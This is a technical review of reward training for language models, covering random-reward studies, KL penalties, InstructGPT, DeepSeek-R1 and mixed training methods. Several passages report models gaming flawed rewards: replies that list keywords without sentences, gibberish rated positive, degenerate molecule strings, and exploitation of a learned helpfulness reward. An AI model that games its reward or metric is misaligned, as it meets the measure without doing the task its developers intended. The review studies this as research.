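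When reward training used this method without likelihood updates, the average score in the negotiation game rose from 2.65 to 7.27, while perplexity rose only from 5.35 to 6.14. The agent reached deals in 87% of negotiations. The number of different messages rose from 58 to 202, and the researchers saw the agent ask about its partner's preferences and vary its offers. Its final score was about 96% of the word-level agent's, and its perplexity increased roughly a quarter as much.

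The likelihood stage needed two adjustments. Such a network is usually trained on plans that depend partly on the human reply it is supposed to produce. That reply is unavailable at test time, so the sentence writer has to work from plans unlike those it learned from, a problem similar to exposure bias. The first adjustment, choosing plans from the conversation alone, lowered perplexity from 80.41 to 5.35. The second was a small penalty for concentrating probability on a few plans. Without it, the agent tried too few alternatives during reward training and reached only 4.23 points instead of 7.27.

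A second task allows a comparison of reward training on words with and without likelihood updates, which Lewis and colleagues left out. MultiWoz contains 10,438 conversations in which an assistant helps someone with requests such as finding a train. The model writes a reply at each of the assistant's turns, but the conversation continues as it did in the original data, so the model has no second agent to exploit or share a code with. The reward depends on whether the replies contain the requested information.

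| Training | Perplexity | BLEU | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 3.98 | 18.9 | 61.0% |
| Reward on words, no likelihood updates | 17.11 | 1.4 | 79.1% |
| Likelihood only, with plans | 4.05 | 19.1 | 57.4% |
| Reward on plans, no likelihood updates | 5.22 | 12.8 | 79.2% |

Both reward-trained models started from likelihood training. The word-level model learned to list train numbers, places and days without forming a sentence, which met the scoring program's criteria. Adding one likelihood update after every 100 reward updates restored readable replies in the published example and improved perplexity and BLEU, but limited the final reward. Language can therefore break down even without a second learning agent when the reward doesn't measure readability, as it did in the news summarizers.

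The plan-based model achieved the same success rate with much better language scores, but its BLEU also fell by a third. Since the sentence generator did not change, the fall must come from the choice of plans. Some of it may be harmless, because a reply that gives more information than the human assistant did will share fewer words with the reference. The rest could come from plans that were rare in the generator's likelihood training, and neither perplexity nor BLEU can distinguish these causes.

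## Tests of whether the reward causes the gains

A higher score after reward training does not prove that the reward caused the gain, because this second stage also trains the model for longer and on its own output. A better control keeps the stage the same but gives every text the same reward, or a random one. If the score still rises, something other than the reward must have caused the gain.

Some researchers suspected that reward training mostly raises the probability of words that were already the most likely after maximum-likelihood training. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this suspicion on translation in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, and called the effect "peakiness".

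### Why sampling reinforces the favourites

Suppose every word earns a reward of 1, there is no baseline, and the model gives its most probable next word a probability of 0.6. REINFORCE samples that word 60% of the time and raises its logit by 0.4 times the learning rate. The other 40% of the time, it samples a different word and lowers the logit of the most probable word by 0.6 times the learning rate. The average change is zero, as it should be for a reward that carries no information. But most updates raise the logit, and a translation system rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, so the increases and decreases may not cancel out in practice.

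An informative reward can favour the same words at first, because the average push on a word's score is proportional to the word's probability. If the most probable word has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the right word has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 2, and the average reward is 0.8, then the most probable word's score rises by 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The right word's score rises by 0.01 × 1.2, or 0.012, which is about an eighth as much even though its reward is twice as large. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the right word's probability can even fall at first.

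Choshen and colleagues measured how long the right word takes to become as probable as the words a model initially favoured. They simulated the last layer of a translation model, which chooses among 30,715 words and word pieces, and took the starting probabilities from a real likelihood-trained Transformer. They gave one word, designated as right, a reward of 2, the ten words the model initially favoured a reward of 1, and all others nothing. This task is easier than real translation because the reward has no noise and applies to a single word.

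Within 100,000 updates, the right word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved even after a million updates, roughly the researchers' estimate of the training real systems receive. Entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell from 3 to about 0.001, leaving practically all the probability on a single word. The simulation also needed a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value, to make any progress. Minimum risk training had similar trouble with words that started in third place or lower, although it made the distribution only slightly more peaked.

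The researchers applied one update with a constant reward to each of 10,000 starting distributions. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, so the distributions sharpened slightly on average without any information about which word was right.

### The same gain from a constant reward

The researchers then trained a real German-to-English Transformer with REINFORCE. They rewarded each word with the average BLEU of 20 rollouts. Entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while BLEU rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, BLEU reached 30.72.

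The two rewards also changed the ranking of words in similar ways. The model put the right word first somewhat more often and second less often, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten. In about half the contexts where the likelihood-trained model's first choice was wrong, the right word was in fourth place or lower. The simulation suggests that REINFORCE would take far too long to promote those words.

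The 0.4-point gain is about as large as the gains in the earlier Transformer experiments, where reward training alone added 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU. Those experiments had no constant-reward control, so some of their gains may not have come from the reward either.

Peakiness does not fully explain the constant-reward result, though. If training only sharpened each distribution, the words would keep the same probability ranking and greedy generation would produce the same text. Beam search could still change its output, because it compares the product of probabilities over several words. A constant reward can change the ranking in a real network, because all contexts share the same parameters, but it is unclear why such changes should improve BLEU.

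Choshen and colleagues also found that learning stopped when they subtracted a constant baseline that brought the average reward to zero. A baseline normally speeds up REINFORCE, as it did in their simulation. They took the stopped learning as further evidence that the gain came from something other than the reward.

A constant reward can't explain the gains of every system in which reward training raised a score. It could not have made the BLEU scores of MIXER's headline models differ so much depending on whether the reward was ROUGE-2 or BLEU, or taught the 2017 news summarizer to write fragments that matched its references.

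### A model moved to a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the earlier test had left the model little to learn, because the reward stage used the same data as likelihood training. They trained one German-to-English Transformer on TED-talk subtitles and another on a much larger collection of other text. Both then had a reward stage on the TED talks, with BLEU as the reward. These are the test scores with a beam of five, averaged over three runs for each kind of reward training:

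| Second stage | Model trained on TED talks | Model trained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on TED references | – | 29.38 |

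The reward mattered a great deal for the model that had to adapt to TED talks. The constant reward increased the probability of the model's top word more than any of the informative rewards did, but BLEU did not improve, so making the distribution more peaked was not enough on its own to improve the translations. The constant reward also lowered the average probability of the correct word by 0.12, whereas a BLEU reward with an average baseline raised it by 0.10.

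The constant-reward score equals the starting score in all three runs, probably because training only made the translations worse and the researchers kept the version of the model that did best on validation data. With a learning rate a tenth as large, training with the constant reward raised the score by 0.09 BLEU on average. Training the model on its own translations of the TED talks, without any reward, did not help either, so the gains did not come merely from seeing new source sentences.

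The evidence is weaker for the model already trained on TED talks, whose best gain was only 0.56 points. The constant reward hardly changed this model, raising the top word's probability by 1%, compared with 28% for BLEU with an average baseline. A constant reward with a higher learning rate might still have produced a small gain like the one in 2019. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that such gains are small because the model has already learned most of what it can from the data.

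Likelihood training on the TED references worked better than training with any of the rewards. If human translations exist, training on them is the better way to adapt a model to a new domain. Rewards are more useful where people can rate translations but nobody has written references, which is the situation the experiment was meant to imitate.

### Baselines and temperature

A baseline matters more in an unfamiliar domain, where the model produces many bad translations. Rescaling the rewards to make the worst ones negative added 0.9 points, and subtracting the running average reward added 1.9. Minimum risk training added 4.5, but it also learns from five translations of each sentence instead of one, so its built-in baseline doesn't explain its whole lead.

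It is still unclear why a baseline helped here but stopped learning in the 2019 study. Raising the probability of every sample may have produced the whole gain in the earlier system, which had little left to learn from BLEU. The two studies also used different networks and training settings.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the sampling temperature $\tau$. The program raises each word's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three words have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 1.2 changes them to 0.74, 0.18 and 0.07, so training samples unlikely words more often. A temperature of 0.8 changes them to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.03.

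For the model already trained on TED talks, peakiness increased less at the higher temperature, and more correct words moved out of the lowest ranks. BLEU barely changed. Reward training can therefore raise low-ranked words, contrary to what the simulation suggested, but this doesn't necessarily improve the translations.

In the new domain, more exploration lowered BLEU, from 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8 to 22.62 at 1 and 21.58 at 1.2. When a model fits the domain poorly, most of the unlikely words are probably wrong, and REINFORCE without a baseline makes them more likely whenever it samples them. With a baseline, BLEU was 24.86 at a temperature of 0.95 and 24.53 at both 1 and 1.05, but these temperatures cover a much narrower range.

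Both groups of researchers accept that the method depends on a good likelihood-trained starting model, though they disagree about the reward. Choshen and colleagues expect improvement only where the starting model is nearly correct. Kiegeland and Kreutzer write that all their methods would fail if training started from random parameters.

### What sharpening might mean for a continuing likelihood term

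Neither study reports a test with a likelihood term in the reward stage, so the term's role has to be inferred. REINFORCE can directly raise the probability of only the words it samples, and it samples fewer different words as the model concentrates its probability on a few. A likelihood loss keeps some probability on the other words and raises the reference word's probability whatever its rank. It could bring good words close to the top of the ranking, where reward training can sample them and favor those that earn more reward.

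The benefit may be small if the model has already trained on the references for a long time. A term that preserves the probability of several words would also preserve that of some bad words.

In the translation benchmarks, adding a likelihood term, which should limit peakiness, raised BLEU further. If peakiness were the main source of the BLEU gains, the added term should have reduced them. This is mild evidence against that explanation, but the comparisons did not include a constant reward. A direct test would keep the likelihood term at the same weight and compare BLEU scores with the original reward and with a constant reward in the reinforcement term.

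### Random rewards for large language models

In 2025 a similar puzzle appeared in large language models. Developers often train these models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4.

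The explanation from 2019 does not directly apply because the researchers used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. A constant reward would therefore produce no updates, and a random reward is as likely to lower an answer's probability as to raise it.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can move a word's probability. GRPO can take several steps on the same batch of answers. With a typical limit of 20%, once a word's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so under random rewards the probability tends to come back down. Likewise, a probability that has fallen by more than 20% tends to come back up. A word that starts with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to pass the upper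 limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only correct it upwards. This gives likely words an advantage even when the reward is random.

This helped Qwen because it already often wrote out Python-like code while solving a problem, without running it, and answers that included such code tended to be better. Random and other uninformative rewards increased the share of these answers from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2, two other families of open models. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that tests without clipping supported this explanation.

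### Memorized answers, biased updates and strong models

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attributed the gains to memorized test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. It never did so on problems released later. Random rewards might therefore have made memorized answers easier to retrieve. The researchers also found that, before training, Qwen scored much better without its chat template, a standard layout for prompts, so some of the apparent gain came only from adapting to the template.

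They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. This resembles the new-domain translation result, where only an informative reward helped.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training algorithms on the same Qwen model. Methods that follow the true gradient of the expected reward, including a version of REINFORCE, left accuracy flat under random rewards and improved it under correct ones. GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. When they tested a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

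The role of clipping is disputed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that it affected at most 0.2% of words when they trained Qwen with random rewards. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, which conflicts with Lambert's account. Clipping did make the model more peaked, while training without it increased entropy. Accuracy could improve in either case, so a more peaked model was not necessarily better, as in the translation experiments.

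Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit more from random rewards because fewer of their answers are wrong, so chance rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. In their experiments, a stronger version of Llama also rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping before its training became unstable. When they trained Qwen on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

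Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested how much the starting model matters using versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers. An early version learned almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. A version from the end of the main training stage gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. After a little more training on selected, higher-quality data, the average gain from random rewards rose to 26.8 points.

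That last average comes from eight runs, four of which showed very large gains. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. Random rewards are therefore an unreliable way to improve a model, even if memorization can't explain all the gains they produce.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave two versions of OLMo 2 the same sampled answers and random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. The quality of the samples can't explain this difference, so something else about the starting model must matter.

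Random rewards can also make a model much worse. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its entropy fell slightly, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32%. When they instead trained on 10,000 prompts of many kinds, entropy rose and the model got worse at everything they tested.

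The GSM8K result is hard to explain by sharpening alone. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) models sharpening as raising each output's probability to a power and rescaling. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, squaring and rescaling gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This helps if the first answer is right and hurts if the second is. A model that gets 86% of problems right should usually benefit from sharpening, so the random updates probably damaged it in some other way.

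*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that training Qwen with random rewards raised its score by only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. Runs with informative rewards did better after about 20 steps. After training with the answer key, the model solved 32 MATH-500 problems that it had failed four times before training, but it could no longer solve 12 others. With random rewards, it gained 25 problems and lost 22, so counting only the newly solved problems would have made random rewards look useful.

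These experiments partly repeat the pattern from translation. An uninformative reward can produce much of the apparent gain when the starting model can already produce the answers or already tends to use a helpful approach, but learning something new usually requires an informative reward. The mechanism probably differs from the one in translation, since a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a constant reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

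### When the right output is rare

Clay and colleagues also tested the limit that the 2019 simulation had suggested, this time with whole sentences. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation and measured its probability before and after training:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
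| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model failed because it never produced the quotation and so never earned the reward. Likelihood training on the quotation raised the probability of producing it to 42.8%, and reward training then raised that to 100%.

A more detailed reward also helped. When Qwen3-1.7B received partial credit for text that resembled the quotation, it learned to produce the quotation nearly 50% of the time. On a hard mathematics problem, another Qwen model improved from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the final answer counted, but to 92.2% when a judge gave credit for intermediate steps. The researchers had designed that reward around the known solution to a single problem, which would be difficult to do for ordinary text. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, it learned some of the intermediate steps from partial credit but never solved the problem.

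## Large language models: likelihood terms and penalties for leaving the pretrained model

Large language models get far more likelihood training than the systems of 2015–2017 did. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and often follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on example answers. Reward training then starts from a model that already writes fluently, which avoids the problem of starting from random parameters. The reward can still lead the model to produce bad text, so many developers penalize it for moving away from the earlier model, and some also add a likelihood term.

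### The penalty in one formula

Let $\rho$ be a frozen copy of the model from before reward training and $\pi$ the model in training. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the adjusted reward is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the new model gives a sentence a probability of 0.01 and the old one gave it 0.0001. The logarithm of the ratio is 4.6, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 takes 0.46 off the reward. A sentence that is equally likely under both models loses nothing. The average of this logarithm over the new model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

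A likelihood term requires reference text, but the penalty requires only the pretrained model, which can score any text the new model generates. Developers can therefore run reward training on prompts for which nobody has written answers.

The optimum is also different. The best policy under the adjusted reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Take the earlier example with two fluent outputs, A and B, and a garbled output C, whose rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. People never write C, but a real model would give it some small probability. If the old model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, the optimum is:

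| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

C received 69% of the probability with a likelihood term of $w=0.1$, and 2% with a penalty of the same nominal strength. This is because the penalty grows whenever the new model writes something that was rare under the pretrained model, while the likelihood term grows only when human text loses probability. But a weak penalty still gives C nearly all the probability, and the result depends on how improbable C was under the pretrained model.

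### From melodies to GPT-2

In *Sequence Tutor*, a year after MIXER, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network by likelihood, then applied a penalty for departing from that pretrained model during reward training. They objected that MIXER and similar methods used likelihood training only as a starting point, and that reward training then overwrote what the model had learned from data. This was a serious drawback if the reward was incomplete, as hand-written rewards usually are.

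The experiments used melodies and molecules instead of prose. A network trained on 30,000 songs learned to predict the next note, and the reward came from rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. After likelihood training alone, 63% of the notes in the network's melodies belonged to excessively repeated stretches. All three versions of the new method cut this to almost zero.

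For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on the music rules alone, starting from the same likelihood-trained network. Its notes had a typical probability of 0.026 under the original network, about what random choice among the 38 options at each step would give, so almost nothing of that network's preferences remained. The three versions that also used the original network's probabilities stayed closer to it, even after three million training steps. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred all three to the original network. The test did not include melodies from the model trained on the rules alone, so it can't show whether staying close to the original network made the music more pleasant.

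In the molecule experiment, the model wrote molecules as strings of characters and learned to earn a high reward by producing the single letter N or a long chain of Cs, for carbon. The researchers had to add explicit penalties for such strings, but the final model still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon is very common in the training data, so the penalty for leaving the pretrained model does little to discourage these molecules.

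*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) credited the penalty to Jaques and her co-authors and applied it to GPT-2, a Transformer pretrained on web pages. The main rewards came from a second network trained to predict which of four texts a person would choose. In one controlled experiment, the reward came from a program that estimates how likely a product review is to be positive. When trained without the penalty, GPT-2 continued passages from novels with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the program rated 99.97% likely to be positive.

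They also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many outputs. The text became more varied but was still gibberish. The penalty also contains such a bonus, so this result suggests that the penalty's other part, the old model's probability, keeps the text readable.

A programming error showed that readable text can still be bad. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, in a way that kept the model close to natural language. The model was supposed to write cheerful continuations, but labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. With the reward reversed, the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

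### Summaries without reference summaries

Ziegler and his co-authors also trained GPT-2 to summarize, which allows a comparison with the 2017 news summarizer. One model went straight from pretraining to reward training and never used the reference summaries. Another first had likelihood training on the references. Both had the penalty, with $\beta=0.1$, and a reward based on 60,000 human choices. On CNN/Daily Mail, the results were:

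| Training after pretraining | ROUGE-1 | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on references | 39.5 | – | 19 of 30 |
| Reward with penalty | 37.4 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| Likelihood on references, then reward with penalty | 40.1 | 30% | 20 of 30 |

The model that skipped training on the references copied whole sentences from the article, chose fairly well which ones to copy, and did not produce the broken sentences seen in 2017. Labelers preferred its summaries to those of the model trained with both stages 74% of the time, and to the human references 84% of the time. But they preferred the first three sentences of the article to its summaries, by 60% to 40%. The researchers suspect that many labelers checked mainly for copying, because that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

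The penalty explains only part of the improvement since 2017. The reward also changed, and a reward learned from people's choices is much less likely than ROUGE to favour fragments. The references still had an effect, as the model trained on them wrote more in its own words and made more mistakes.

### InstructGPT: a penalty and a likelihood term together

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both restraints, the likelihood term and the penalty, and varied each. To make GPT-3, OpenAI's large pretrained model, follow instructions, they had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank the model's outputs. They trained the model on the examples by likelihood, trained a reward network on the rankings, and then ran reward training with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. They called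 the resulting models InstructGPT.

Reward training with the penalty made the model worse at several standard tests, so they mixed in likelihood updates on random passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. The full objective, to be maximized, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

with $\beta=0.02$ and $\gamma=27.8$. The old model $\rho$ is the one trained on example answers. Since the reward has weight 1, the mixing weight $w$ is 27.8, thousands of times the value in the 2017 summarizer. The two are hardly comparable, because this likelihood term applies to general text and not to answers, and the rewards are on different scales.

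These are scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Likelihood on example answers | Reward with penalty | Reward with penalty and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
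| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding the pretraining text recovered all of the performance lost on SQuAD and about three quarters of that lost on DROP and translation. Labelers' preferences hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers under the standard question format fell from 75% to 69% in the largest model and from 52% to 29% in the smallest.

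Raising the penalty was an alternative to the extra updates, which doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues tried it on the smallest model with $\gamma=0$, penalizing divergence from GPT-3 itself. Even at $\beta=2$, a hundred times the usual value, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. With the usual penalty, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored scores on both datasets.

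The likely reason is that the penalty applies only to what the model writes in response to the training prompts. These prompts were over 96% English and came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted things like stories and ideas. Because all the model's abilities share the same parameters, reward training can change how it translates French even if it never translates French during that training. The penalty would not reflect that change, but likelihood updates on varied text can counteract it.

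The penalty was still needed when training included likelihood updates on pretraining text. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with these updates when the penalty weight $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and the best values were between 0.01 and 0.02. It seems that the penalty mainly preserved the quality of the answers, while the likelihood term helped the model keep abilities that the training prompts rarely required.

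The likelihood term also made training more stable. Without it, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged. Google had kept a likelihood term in its 2016 translation system for the same reason. Even with the likelihood term, when Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

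None of this tests the exact 2017 mixture, which would have kept likelihood updates on the example answers during reward training. The experiment shows that a likelihood term can do something a penalty can't, but the choice of text for the likelihood term may matter as much as the term's weight.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reward training straight after pretraining

*DeepSeek-R1*, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes two models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and went directly from pretraining to reward training on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers, but not on the quality of the reasoning text.

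For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and GRPO compared their rewards. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model also learned, without examples, to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. Reward training without a supervised stage can therefore work very well when the pretrained model already solves some problems and a program can check the answers.

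However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. As with the negotiating bots of 2017, the reward did not depend on the language the model used.

The penalty for leaving the old model was weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the developers replaced the old model with the current one every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of training. After the first replacement, the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model rather than the pretrained one, so the model's language could keep drifting gradually with little penalty. The developers wanted the model to find its own ways of reasoning, and a strong penalty for leaving a fixed model might have prevented that.

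The second model, DeepSeek-R1, began with likelihood training on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The next stage was reward training with an extra reward for consistent language:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A solution to an English problem with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9. The developers then ran another round of likelihood training, on both reasoning and general writing, and a final round of reward training. They report that the language reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. The likelihood term produced the same kind of tradeoff in the 2017 summarizer.

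The language reward only counts words, so a muddled argument written entirely in English would get the full reward. Some of the improvement in readability presumably came from the examples. The developers also did not rely on the penalty to contain a flawed reward. In the final round, they used a learned reward for helpfulness only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit it.

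### Both losses in a single stage

DeepSeek-R1 alternates between full stages of maximum-likelihood training and reinforcement learning. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 combine the two in one stage. They usually train on mathematics problems with solutions written by a stronger model, so the likelihood term now trains the model to imitate another model's text instead of a person's. Most of these methods change the mixing weight during training, but they differ in what determines it.

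*SRFT* (2025) uses the model's entropy $H$ to set the weights of two training terms. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the likelihood loss on the demonstrations has weight $0.5\,e^{-H}$, and the reward term for the model's own successful answers has weight $0.1\,e^{H}$. The likelihood weight is nearly twice the reward weight at an entropy of 0.5 (0.30 against 0.16), but only a quarter of it at 1.5 (0.11 against 0.45). The reasoning is that likelihood training changes probabilities broadly while reward training makes finer adjustments, so strong imitation could disrupt a model that is still uncertain. SRFT reached an average accuracy of 59.1% on mathematics, 9 points above models that had only reward training after pretraining.

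CHORD, from *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), reduces the likelihood loss from 90% of the total weight to 5% over the first 200 steps, so $w$ falls from 9 to about 0.05. The researchers also tried several constant weights and found that these could do worse than reward training alone, apparently because the model kept being pulled between its own way of reasoning and the expert's. They also found it crucial to weight each word of the demonstrations separately. Long expert solutions helped with mathematics but could hurt when the model had to use software tools, so the right amount of imitation depends on the task.

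Other rules depend on the model's success on each problem. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such rule, HPT, in which the model attempts each problem several times. If the share of correct answers is at or below a threshold, training uses only the likelihood loss for that problem. Otherwise it uses only the reward loss. A demonstration is most useful when every attempt fails, because GRPO then provides no learning signal. A later method, LESE, makes the change gradual by increasing the weight on the reward with the share of good answers and the variation in their rewards.

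### The comparison with two separate stages

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that faulty baselines accounted for much of these methods' apparent advantage over the usual approach of likelihood training followed by reward training.

To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into pieces and adds up their gradients. From September 2024, a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used library, could make it use only the gradient from the first piece. A second bug, in other software, gave every piece the same weight even if some had far more words than others. Fixing both raised the average score of a likelihood-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0, and most of the gain came from the DeepSpeed fix. The DeepSpeed bug had weakened only the baselines, because the mixed methods ran on different software.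 Early versions of that software also had the second bug, so the researchers fixed it when they reran two of the mixed methods.

*SRFT* trained its likelihood baseline at a tenth of the learning rate used in the other papers. With better settings, the method's lead over likelihood training shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Limozin and his co-authors then ran the two-stage recipe with correct software. They also reran two mixed methods, LUFFY, which adds expert solutions to the model's own answers during reward training, and ReLIFT, which alternates reward training with likelihood updates on problems the model can't solve. For the others they used published scores. The first two columns are for Qwen and the last is for Llama 3.1 8B:

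| Training after pretraining | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge | Mathematics, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Likelihood, then reward | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |

On mathematics, the two-stage recipe scored highest with both models, and this result did not depend on a long reward stage. With 50 reward steps instead of 500, Qwen still scored 55.6, and the whole procedure took a little over half as much computation as LUFFY.

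The gap is much larger for Llama, whose pretraining included less mathematics. Pretrained Llama seldom finds a correct answer, so a mixed method gets little from its reward loss at first, and LUFFY's average reward hardly rose in 500 steps. This is a milder version of the problem that MIXER was meant to solve. After full likelihood training, Llama began the reward stage with about 60% of its answers correct. The random-reward experiments raised doubts about memorized test problems for Qwen, but these doubts apply less to the Llama result.

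SRFT, which mixes the two kinds of training, beat the two-stage recipe by 2.6 points in one column, which covers science and general knowledge, subjects outside the training data. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, likelihood training alone scored 24.6, about what guessing would give. Reward training raised this to 40.6, and SRFT scored 46.4. A long stage of likelihood training alone may damage other abilities, and mixing may partly avoid this.

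The comparison has some weak points. LUFFY and ReLIFT had one run each, and the published Llama scores for SRFT and HPT used a different prompt format. All the experiments trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and none included CHORD.

The mixed methods all started directly from the pretrained model because they were meant to replace the two stages with one. Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed stage might still help after proper likelihood training, and that none of the papers they examined had tried this. The translation systems of 2016 to 2018 were trained in that order, and a likelihood term improved them.
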